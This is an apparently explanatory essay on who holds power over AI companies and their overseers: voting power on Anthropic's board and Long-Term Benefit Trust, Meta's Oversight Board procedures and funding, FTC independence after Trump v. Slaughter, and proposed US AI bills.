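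If the three directors whom the trust did not choose were opposed, the trust's four would all have to agree, as the four directors at OpenAI did. If the seven directors' views fall on one scale and those three sit together at one end, the deciding say belongs to the median member, who is whichever of the trust's four is closest to them. Neither side may think of that person as powerful. If the trust picks three firm directors and one who usually agrees with management, the board will usually agree with management on the questions that divide it.

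The trustees can remove Class T directors as well as elect them, so a director may think twice before siding with the other three. But replacing someone takes time and attracts attention, and the board may have already made a decision about a launch by then.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, spent Thanksgiving weekend in 2023 telling investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time. The strongest point in his favour is that Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider shareholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh those interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The trust's appointees have the same duty as other directors, so they could not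 simply disregard shareholders.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less certain. Asked whether something similar could happen at Anthropic, she told TheWrap, "Yes, I think we could." Her caution seems justified, because the duty to weigh shareholders' interests would make the directors more careful about dismissing a successful chief executive but would not prevent them from doing so.

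*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that the Swiss magazine Bilanz ran in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trust can do so mainly indirectly. The company must notify it in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This notice doesn't give the trustees a veto, but it gives them time to act, presumably through the directors they chose.

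### An empty seat and a casting vote

In April 2026 the trust elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, and the company announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. That majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the four directors the trust had appointed, resigned. The trustees had still not replaced him when loops described the board on October 7.

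This left six directors, three chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Amodei, the chief executive, was one of the three others, so his side would have won any vote that split the board between these two groups.

A board of six on which one member breaks ties reaches the same decisions as it would if that member had two of seven votes, so the vacancy had in effect given the trust's missing vote to the chief executive. On the Banzhaf measure of voting power, each director on a full board of seven scores 0.3125. On the board of six, the chief executive scores 0.625, because the chief executive's vote decides the outcome unless at least four of the other five directors vote the same way. Each of the other directors scores 0.25.

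The conflict-of-interest exception probably covers the case people worry about most, a vote on whether to dismiss Amodei. He would presumably have to stand aside, and the trust's three directors would then outnumber the remaining two. He would have no obvious conflict in votes on safety budgets, release dates or government contracts, so the casting vote would count.

Unlike the United States at the World Trade Organization, the trust weakened its own side by leaving vacant a seat that only it could fill. Loops thought the trustees should fill it without further delay. The delay may have been justified, since a suitable candidate must understand AI, accept scrutiny before a huge share offering and have no conflict of interest. Loops presumes that Kreps left because of such a conflict. But an appointing authority with a majority of one needs a replacement ready, and the trust evidently did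 not have one.

### Four founders out of seven

Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides.

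So any four of the seven founders direct 50.1% of the general vote. Because the founders' decision always settles that vote, each founder has the same chance of being pivotal among all the shareholders as among the seven, 0.3125. Every other shareholder's chance is zero, and the prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

These four founders control less than the 50.1% suggests. The Class F share decides general resolutions and the election of directors outside the trust's majority, which means three seats on a board of seven. It has no vote on the other four. If the trustees decide by simple majority, four founders and three trustees are enough to elect the entire board.

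Under the agreement, if a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so the Class A majority decides. A deal lawyer wrote in the Legal 500 that he would not have thought of giving the tie-break to the public. With seven founders, a tie is possible only if someone abstains, but the chance of a tie changes with each departure. The table assumes that every remaining founder votes independently and is equally likely to choose either side.

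| Founders remaining | Votes needed to direct the share | Chance that a given founder is pivotal | Chance that a tie passes the decision to Class A holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Four | 0.3125 | 0 |
| Six | Four | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Five | Three | 0.375 | 0 |
| Four | Three | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Three | Two | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two, for a limited time | Two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If one founder left, the other six would not gain power. Class A shareholders would settle any three-to-three split, as the seventh founder would have, so the departing founder's vote would in effect pass to them. A second departure would take that vote away from them again, because five founders cannot split evenly. Even a tie would not leave the choice entirely to outsiders, because the founders also hold Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder had between 241 and 245 million of these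 shares at the end of September, or about 1.7 billion in total.

If three founders remain, two people direct a majority of the general vote. The arrangement has no expiry date. Fortune reported in October 2026 that it ends only after the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. During those 90 days, the reported terms would still leave the majority with one or two people. Two founders would have to agree, or the Class A holders would decide. A single founder would apparently need nobody's agreement. The 90 days look like a transition period and would matter only if an important shareholder vote fell within them.

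The coin-toss figures almost certainly exaggerate how often one founder will cast the deciding vote. The seven left OpenAI together, and some have known one another for more than a decade. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, calls them a bloc that has stayed united. Seven people who nearly always agree rarely split four to three. It would be more useful to know which founders would have to change sides to break up the bloc, but there are no published votes that would show this.

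Pairs of directors who vote together could have more influence than individuals. Nothing published shows that the Amodei siblings always vote together, but if they did, they would have the same influence as the chief executive with his casting vote on a board of six. The pair would be pivotal in 62.5% of the possible votes and each of the other five founders in 25%. The other five could outvote the pair only if at least four of them voted together.

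Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will be up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). American companies once used this structure to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large ones have since given it up. Anthropic would be better protected than those companies were, because as long as the trust kept its share, an investor who bought every Class A share could elect only a minority of the directors, and would have to wait years to elect even those.

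The trust would therefore become much stronger if the founders left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while the Class F share lasts, and the trust will run it afterwards.

### Overruling the trust

A large enough supermajority of shareholders has always been able to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Earlier reports put the threshold at 75% and later at 85%. The difference matters because it lowers the share of votes needed to block a change from just over 25% to just over 15%, which a few large investors or the founders alone might hold.

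People disagreed about whether this was a weakness. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. The paper judged Anthropic's the better model, even though it had not removed the tension between mission and profit. One important difference it found was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust. That power makes investors readier to put money into the company, and it also gives trustees a reason to avoid decisions that would make investors want to use it.

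Loops found no provision in the September 2026 version of the company's charter that let other shareholders overrule the trust. The charter allowed the T share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was private. The charter also mentioned a "Voting Agreement", apparently with the trust as a party, and loops said it might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the trustees would have less choice of directors than the public rules suggest.

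The offering changed who can challenge the trust. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Class E expires when Class F does, so this power ends once too few founders remain. The trust has no end date, but Fortune reported in October that its terms can be amended.

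This protection differs from the one investors had. A supermajority of investors would probably move against the trust if it cost them money. Founders and employees would move against it if they thought it was wrong about the mission, or if it tried to remove someone they wanted to keep. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, Anthropic's employees have some formal votes, and those who have pledged the most to charity have the most votes.

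If the old thresholds, which were designed to make the trust hard to change, had applied to general votes after the offering, the founders' 50.1% would have given them a veto over any change. Even with the founders in favor, an 85% threshold would have required another 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote, and a 75% threshold would have required about half.

Whether this matters depends on what the trust is for. If it is meant to keep outside investors from pushing Anthropic towards quick profits, the present terms are stronger than the old ones, because investors can no longer do much against the trust. If it is also meant to restrain the founders, for instance when they want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous, the terms are weaker, because the founders would have a large say in any decision to remove that restraint. Public arguments for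 the trust have usually relied on the first purpose, but the word "independent" implies the second.

### What the trustees are known to have done

Anthropic said in 2023 that it aimed to give directors the right "accountability and incentives" for decisions that would affect people far outside the company. The reasoning is sound but limited. A director who depends on shareholders for a seat has a reason to put the share price first. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, unlike everyone else who can elect directors after the offering. The founders' fortunes will still depend on Anthropic's shares, even after their pledges.

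A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* distinguished two ways oversight can fail. It can be ineffective by design, because the rules let somebody cancel it, or ineffective in practice, because the people in charge don't use powers that look adequate on paper. The commenter thought the second would be more worrying, since reading the rules would not reveal it.

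There is limited evidence of how the arrangement has worked in practice. Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. In December 2023 it was entitled to elect one. It did not have a majority until April 2026, and lost it within weeks. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, reviewing the arrangement in light of the share offering, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority of the board.

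The appointments have been hard to trace. When Chris Liddell, a former official in President Trump's White House, joined the board, Anthropic's announcement did not mention that the trust had chosen him. Loops worked it out by elimination. Outsiders should not have to do that to hold trustees responsible for their choices.

The directors it has chosen are nonetheless the clearest sign of the trust's influence. Besides Narasimhan and Liddell, it elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who is now the lead independent director. When Anthropic went public, Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust had chosen every member of the committee closest to its mission. With one vote each, neither could pass anything without the other.

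None of the three made his name in AI safety. Thezvi argues that the trust looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body, and these appointments fit that description. An experienced executive may be better than a researcher at getting answers from management, and less easily intimidated by it. But if selection matters as much here as it does in the courts, these directors may weigh an uncertain risk differently from a safety researcher. The trustees have mostly chosen directors who spent their careers running large organisations. They may well have intended this, and it makes a confrontation like OpenAI's less likely.

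There is no public case of trustees replacing a director over a safety dispute, or of their four directors outvoting the other three. The trustees may have had no reason to object, they may have raised concerns in private that management accepted, or they may never have tested their powers.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, The Standard reports. Such companies need not have an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. The trust is an outside check on Anthropic, and its designers may not have wanted it to help a founder join that committee. Amodei also has a vote in the company that elects the directors the trust does not.

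## How does Meta's Oversight Board decide, and how independent is it of Meta?

Meta's Oversight Board gives written reasons for its rulings, and Meta must carry out the rulings unless doing so would break the law. Some of the rulings involve AI, either because someone used it to make the post or because Meta's automated systems handled the complaints. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, do not publish their decisions, so outsiders have to judge the trustees by the directors they choose.

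In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, decided on September 17, 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video as hate speech against refugees. The video was realistic but apparently AI-generated, and in it a Scottish councillor seemed to excuse rapes by refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not pass it to a human reviewer, even after both appealed. The other person then took the case to the Board.

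Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies need similar independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. They also criticize the "near-total opacity" of Anthropic's trust. Both sit on the Oversight Board, so they have an interest in its reputation. Whether the board is a good model depends on who really decides its cases and how much influence Meta has over those people.

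### From an appeal to a ruling

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board once Meta has turned them down, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board's staff filter these into a longlist. Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), a committee of at least five board members then picks a shortlist. Meta's lawyers remove any case the board is not allowed to hear, such as one where a ruling could expose the company to prosecution. The committee chooses from the rest, by simple majority if it cannot agree. On a committee of five, three members can therefore decide which cases the board hears, though a majority of the whole board can override them.

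Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a panel of five members decides each standard case. The draw is random among the available members, except that at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. This exception gives extra influence to members from regions with few members on the board. If a region had only one member, that person would sit on every standard case mainly affecting it, while a purely random draw from a 20-person board would put each member on one case in four on average.

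All five panel members must take part and none may abstain, so the panel cannot tie. They aim for consensus, but three votes are enough to decide a case. The member who has gone longest without leading a panel leads the new one, and either drafts the ruling or asks a colleague to.

The draft then goes to every member of the board. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), a new panel must hear the case again if a majority of the entire board asks for it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook establishes oversight board to review content moderation decisions* describes this step as majority approval, but under the charter, on a board of 20, a ruling stands even if ten members object. The bylaws generally count only the members present, so with a quorum of 11, six votes would be enough to send a ruling back. The charter prevails where it conflicts with the bylaws, so a board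 of 20 appears to need 11 votes.

Meta's lawyers check the final text for private information but cannot change its substance, and Meta then has about a week to comply. The published ruling includes any minority view but not the names of the panel members. This anonymity protects them from the public, but perhaps not from Meta. Meta built and maintains the software that stores the case files and, under the rulebook, forms the panels. Nothing published suggests that Meta has used the software to find out who sat on a panel.

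When Meta asks for an urgent ruling, the board's co-chairs decide whether to give one. They can assign the case to a sitting panel or form a new one based on expertise and availability. The rest of the board does not vote, so the panel's vote is final. In April 2026, Carozza and San Martín announced in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that one co-chair had joined them and two others had reached the six-year limit. That appears to leave three co-chairs, so two of them could decide who rules on an urgent case.

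| Stage | Who votes | Votes needed | If there are too few votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a case | A committee of at least five members | A simple majority | The board does not hear the case, unless a majority of all members overrides the committee |
| Deciding the case | A panel of five | Three | Cannot happen, because nobody may abstain |
| Reviewing the draft | All 20 members | 11 to order a new panel | The panel's ruling stands |
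| Accepting an urgent case from Meta | The co-chairs | A majority | The case gets no urgent ruling |

### What the second vote does to a swing member

Except in urgent cases, the rest of the board can overturn a panel's ruling, so a swing member on a panel has less power than a three-to-two vote suggests. If each of the 20 members is equally likely to want a post left up or taken down, each panel member's vote decides the panel's ruling in 37.5% of cases, as it would on any five-member board.

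Suppose that in a standard case everyone who disagrees with the ruling votes for a re-review, and that the new panel does what the board's majority wants. The two outvoted panel members then need nine of the 15 members outside the panel to join them. The swing member can therefore secure either result only if those 15 split eight to seven, which happens 39% of the time. This lowers the chance that the swing member settles the case from 0.375 to about 0.15.

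The second vote matters most when the panel's majority disagrees with the board's. Suppose 11 members want to leave a post up and nine want to remove it. Leaving aside the regional seat, about 40% of the possible panels would have a majority from the nine. In an urgent case, such a panel's ruling would stand. In a standard case, the 11 could send it back only if they all voted to do so. Each of them is therefore pivotal, because the ruling would stand if even one preferred to avoid a quarrel. If they did send it back, the new panel could also have a majority from the nine, although its members would know that most of their colleagues disagreed with the first ruling.

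The bylaws do not require the annual report to include the number of re-reviews, so it is hard to know how often members use this power. It may affect rulings even if members rarely use it, because a panel that expects objections has a reason to write a more moderate draft.

### Who chooses the members

Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board, and then Meta and the co-chairs chose the other members together. The board started with 20 members in May 2020. In 2023 it announced that 17 of its original members had begun second terms and that Meta would stop helping to select members after two more appointments. The board had expected to grow to 40 members but decided that 26 was best for running its panels and committees. By July 2026 it was back to 20 members, according to its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

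A committee of board members now proposes candidates, and each needs a majority vote of the board. The trustees of the trust that funds the board then appoint or reject them. Meta selects these trustees, who can block a candidate but can appoint only people the board has approved. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six trustees, the most the bylaws allow, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School.

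Members can serve up to three three-year terms. Renewal is automatic for anyone who has fulfilled their contract, so a member who wants another term has little reason to please Meta or the trustees. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. The board can also ask for a removal by a two-thirds vote of the other members, which on a board of 20 means 13 of 19. Under the bylaws, the managers of the board's company decide on removals and need the trustees' consent, but the same six people fill both roles, so the consent isn't an independent check.

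Co-chairs have less protection. The managers can remove them from that post without a board vote, and the bylaws do not require a reason. The co-chairs are also managers, but the six trustees outnumber them. A dismissed co-chair would remain an ordinary member but could no longer accept urgent cases or chair the committees that choose cases and candidates. Demoting a co-chair would be an easier way for Meta's trustees to influence the board's work than removing a member from the board.

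### Rulings against Meta and rulings that divide the board

Meta helped to choose many of the board's members, which could make them reluctant to rule against it, but the board often does. In *Platform Oversight in Practice*, Chala (2026) analyzed 147 decisions from 2020 to 2025. In 61 of them, Meta had changed its mind after the board picked the case, and all but one of these counted as reversals. The other 86 went to a full review, and 72 of those ended in a clear decision for or against Meta. Among these 72, the board overturned Meta in 64% of cases when the post was in English and 73% when it was in another language, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

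The members ruled against Meta in about two out of three contested cases. This is good evidence that they don't simply side with Meta, but it doesn't measure how independent they are, because the committee chooses which cases to hear. A committee that wanted to look independent could pick posts on which Meta had made obvious mistakes. Chala cites the law professor Evelyn Douek's argument that the board often avoids the hardest cases.

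Chala recorded the outcome of each case but not whether anyone dissented. Even a count of minority views would not show how often one vote was decisive, because the Oversight Board doesn't report how many members took each side. In the ruling on the councillor's video, a minority thought the post attacked a politician's supposed views and not refugees as a group. The members also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. A majority wanted a label marking it as high-risk AI content, one minority wanted a milder label, and another wanted removal. These options can be ordered from mildest to strictest, and the majority chose the middle one, as Black's theorem predicts.

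If the three positions on the councillor's video were those of the five-member panel alone, the panel must have split three, one and one, since a majority needed three votes. Each member of the majority would then have been pivotal, because no option would have had a majority without that member's vote. But the ruling attributes the positions to the Board, and members outside the panel can comment on drafts, so the minorities may have been larger.

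In April 2025 the Oversight Board published rulings on 11 cases at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*. David Inserra, who used to work on Meta's content rules, reviewed most of them for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington. A majority voted to leave up two posts critical of transgender people's use of women's bathrooms and participation in women's sports, while a substantial minority wanted them removed. In two other cases, a majority ordered Meta to remove posts against immigration, while the minority wanted to allow more speech.

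If the whole board had voted on both pairs, at least one member would have been in both majorities, because any two majorities of the same group overlap. Those members would be the swing members, willing to allow one kind of post but not the other. With separate panels, the difference could also have come from which members were drawn for each panel. Inserra suspects a divide between members with an American view of free speech and members with European and international views, who are more willing to restrict it. This is hard to test because the votes are anonymous.

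### The Cato Institute's figures

Inserra later wrote a summary for the Cato Institute of his working paper on more than 100 Oversight Board cases. The board let posts he coded as left-wing stay up in 90% of cases, and posts he coded as right-wing in 41%. Among rulings that set general rules for speech, about 60% expanded expression and 40% restricted it, though he thought the restrictive ones were more forceful and far-reaching.

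The gap between 90% and 41% is too large to ignore, but it does not establish political bias, because the committee does not pick cases at random and the two groups of posts may have differed in more than politics. If it mostly chose left-wing posts that Meta had removed by mistake and right-wing posts that users had reported as hate speech, a neutral panel could have produced the same gap. Inserra's summary also does not give the number of posts in each group. A better test would compare posts that made similar claims about different groups of people, using coders who did not know how the board had ruled.

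Inserra spent four years on Meta's content policy teams, where he supported the board's work, according to the Cato Institute's staff profile *David Inserra*. He has written that he expected the board to do more for free expression. He is not a neutral observer, but he is not hostile to the board either. Cato was also connected to the board through John Samples, a Cato vice president who was a board member in 2023, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *John Samples on The Oversight Board and Content Moderation* (2023).

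Two of the board's co-chairs have answered general criticism of its approach to speech, though neither was responding to Inserra's paper. Paolo Carozza told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that the board does not want to censor speech but will restrict it when there is a "substantial connection to tangible harm". Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, told conservative outlets that the board had protected conservative views. Techdirt's *Meta’s ‘Facebook Supreme Court’ Touted As Success By Conservative Member* mocked his claim as confirmation bias.

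### The money

Members do not depend on Meta for their seats, but the board depends on Meta for money. Meta funds the trust that pays the board's members and staff. Under the bylaws, Meta cannot take back what it has given, but it decides how much to give next after reviewing the trust's reports on how well the board works. In 2024, Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA.

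On April 2, 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) noted that the news came at the end of a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its content moderation and given more of the work to AI.

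On May 28 the board announced that Meta would add $13 million to keep it running through 2028. That is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024, so the board may have to hear fewer cases. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza said Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond publicly to recommendations.

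Unlike a threat to a seat, a threat to the budget cannot target one pivotal member, but it gives all 20 members the same reason to avoid a fight with Meta. Any caution would probably appear first in the choice of cases, because three committee members can pass over a difficult case without anyone having to write a ruling, whereas a weak ruling is public and critics can compare it with earlier ones.

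The cuts came the year after the board rebuked Meta for "hastily" ending its US fact-checking programme, but no source reports that Meta linked them to a ruling. Platformer reported other, plausible reasons, including Meta's shift to automated moderation and its need to save money for AI infrastructure. Members could still worry about retaliation without proof of it.

The board has continued to rule against Meta since the new money arrived. It overturned Meta's decision on the councillor's video in September, and in October its co-chairs issued a public statement about Meta's handling of election content (Oversight Board, 2026). These are weak tests of its independence, because Meta had already secured the budget through 2028. The pressure will be greater in 2027 and 2028, when the board will need to know whether Meta will fund it for another period. Members who joined in 2020 may feel less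 pressure because they are serving their last terms, which run until about 2029, while newer members could hope to serve longer.

The board's rulings are binding, but Meta can obey every one and still end the arrangement by not renewing the board's funding. Douek wrote in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* that the board has power over Meta only for as long as Meta allows, although she also credited it with meaningful reforms.

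Income from other companies would make the Oversight Board less dependent on Meta, and its members have suggested advising AI developers. According to Quartz (2026), this would require changes to the board's legal documents, and it is unclear whether Meta would allow it. Any change to the charter needs the agreement of Meta and of majorities of the trustees and the board. Platformer reported that the trust could instead break with Meta and create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. That body would have no power over Meta unless Meta agreed to a new contract.

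## How much control do governments keep over the boards they appoint?

Meta could end the Oversight Board by declining to fund it, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no such power over the FTC, which gets its authority and money from Congress. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

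The FTC is much less independent of the government, because the President can dismiss its two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, at will.

### What the dismissals of 2025 changed

Congress designed the FTC in 1914 so that one president could not easily take it over, which is why it limited how many commissioners could belong to the same party and staggered their terms. The commissioners originally elected their own chair, but the President now appoints the chair.

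In January 2025, at the start of his second term, President Trump made Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republicans on the Federal Trade Commission, its chair. Lina Khan, the Democrat whom Ferguson replaced as chair, then resigned, leaving two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Trump dismissed both in March.

President Trump did not need to dismiss the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats to get a Republican majority. He had already nominated Mark Meador, who joined in April 2025 and would have given the party three votes to two. But the dismissals meant that a Republican who disagreed with the other two could no longer win by voting with the Democrats.

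Removing the two Democrats makes a large difference even if the three Republicans rarely disagree. If each Republican independently breaks with the party in one case out of ten, and the Democrats always vote the other way, the party's position loses about 27% of the time. Without the Democrats, it loses only when at least two Republicans break with the party in the same case, which happens a little under 3% of the time. Koenig (2026), in *A Single-Party FTC May Make Complaint OKs Easier, At A Cost*, describes this change as the loss of a "moderating influence", which came from having to win over commissioners of both parties.

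The third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, left in November 2025 to become a federal prosecutor in Utah. The FTC's statute lets the remaining two commissioners, Ferguson and Meador, use all of the commission's powers despite the vacancies, as Mondaq's *FTC Down To Two Commissioners After (Former) Commissioner Holyoak Leaves* (2025) points out. Each now has a Banzhaf measure of 0.5, compared with 0.375 on a full commission. If one of them recused himself because of a conflict of interest, the quorum would apparently fall to one and the other could act alone.

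In November 2026 Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige to Bedoya's old seat. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026) describes him as the head of the bureau that enforces consumer protection law. His staff are therefore probably running the investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, and as a commissioner he could vote on any resulting case. He would be the third Republican, and the party limit does not require a president to fill the other two seats.

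### Accountability against expertise

Commissioners owed their protection from dismissal to *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a Hoover appointee, two years into a seven-year term, and after Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts, by investigating companies and judging cases, and so did not use the kind of power that a president must control.

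The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the six-justice majority, noted that the FTC now enforces some 80 statutes. The agency also writes rules with the force of law and has won penalties as large as $2.5 billion. Roberts classed all of this as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President.

Roberts's main argument was that when one elected person is responsible for how the government enforces the law, voters know whom to blame for a bad decision and can vote that person out. If officials the President cannot dismiss share that power, blame is harder to place. He added that protecting officials from the President does not free them from politics, because they tend to depend more on Congress.

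Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that some decisions should rest on expertise, judgement and the public good as well as on who won the last election. She also argued that the FTC's safeguards depend on one another. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can get around the party limit by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can cut short any fixed term. Enough dismissals could reduce a commission to its chair.

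Presidents influenced the old FTC too, and Sotomayor did not claim otherwise. They appointed its chair and shaped its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, similarly observed that these agencies were never led by neutral experts alone. This weakens the argument from expertise, at least for the commissioners themselves. Sotomayor's argument about the safeguards is stronger, because the FTC had no Democrats left by the time of the ruling.

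The argument from accountability works only if voters can tell when a president has influenced a decision. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reports that senators asked Ferguson about this in April. He said nobody at the White House had asked him to take up or drop a case, but he had discussed policy questions before the FTC with the President's advisers. He would not comment on any conversations with Trump himself. If a company escapes a penalty after such a conversation, voters are no better able to assign the blame than before.

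Ferguson and Meador both welcome the change. Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) quotes Ferguson calling the President's power to dismiss commissioners "necessary to ensure democratic accountability". Meador said in September that independence had become an excuse for incompetence (Keith, *FTC’s Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*, 2026). He thinks the agency spent too much effort defending its independence and too little developing the law on unfair competition.

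### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025, saying that she might have made false statements in mortgage documents. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the majority said a cause for dismissal must suggest that a governor is unfit for the post, and that a president's wish for a more congenial replacement is not enough. The majority also said Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a chance to respond and a deadline for doing so. But according to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, the Court did not fully define cause, so a president could try again with better evidence or a fairer procedure.

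Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases. Six justices voted to let Trump dismiss Slaughter, so one switch would not have changed that result. In *Cook*, one switch would have let him remove a central bank governor during the lawsuit. Roberts and Kavanaugh, who saw a difference between the agencies, therefore settled the outcome for the Federal Reserve. Of the four dissenters in *Cook*, Clarence Thomas would have struck down the governors' protection from removal, while Samuel Alito, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett objected mainly that the Court was deciding too much too soon.

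The majority in *Cook* relied on history, holding that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which operated outside the President's control. An AI regulator would have no comparable predecessor. Congress could argue that political interference in AI safety would be as dangerous as interference in interest rates, but the Court's reasoning offers little support for that argument.

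### From the median commissioner to the President

A president who can fire commissioners at will can change a commission's median member without appointing anyone. Suppose five commissioners are deciding how much to fine an AI company. One wants no fine, and the others want $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $60 million. The company pays nothing unless the commission acts.

| Whom the President dismisses | What the remaining members want | Result |
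|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None, $10m, $20m, $40m, $60m | $20m |
| The two strictest | None, $10m, $20m | $10m |
| The three strictest | None, $10m | No fine, because the two disagree |
| The two most lenient | $20m, $40m, $60m | $40m |
| The three most lenient | $40m, $60m | Between $40m and $60m |

The Senate has to approve new commissioners but has no say over dismissals, so a president could produce any of these results alone. The last row depends on the FTC's quorum shrinking as commissioners leave. With a fixed quorum of three, a commission of two could not impose a fine.

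The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before an agency acts. Such rules would discourage dismissals by a president who wants the agency to act, but not by one who wants it to leave a company alone, because an agency without enough members cannot act.

A president may be able to control a commission without dismissing anyone, because after the dismissals of 2025, commissioners who want to keep their posts can guess which votes would get them dismissed. If commissioners follow the President whenever the President has a view, their own judgement matters only in the remaining cases. If those are half of all cases, the chance that a given member's own judgement settles a case on a full commission falls from 0.375 to about 0.19. The chance is probably lower for AI, where the White House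 has already told the FTC to review its old orders.

The President's control still has limits. A commissioner willing to lose the post can vote against the President, and the vote counts unless a later commission reopens the matter, as happened with Rytr. Courts can overturn the FTC's orders. Nothing published shows that the White House directed the investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. Ferguson's testimony in April cannot settle this, because it came before the investigation began in the summer.

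Gorsuch raised a concern that applies to Anthropic in particular. A company that is out of favour might survive pressure from one agency, he wrote, but a president who controls all of them can use their powers together. In 2026 Anthropic faced an FTC investigation, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and export controls on its models. Different parts of the government took these steps, possibly for unrelated reasons, but the president can now dismiss the people in charge of each.

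### Three bills without a commission

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate the most capable AI models, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They mention no commission or voting board in any of the three. The President can fire the Commerce Secretary without cause, as presidents could with department heads long before *Slaughter*.

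The table adds the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Politico published it in October, and The Next Web described its terms.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Who would test it | What happens if the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Independent organisations | The company can release it |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by refusing approval | Independent organisations | The company cannot release it |
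| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside the company | The company can release it if it meets the government's standards |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, if the government proves its case | Independent evaluators, who need no licence | The company can release it |

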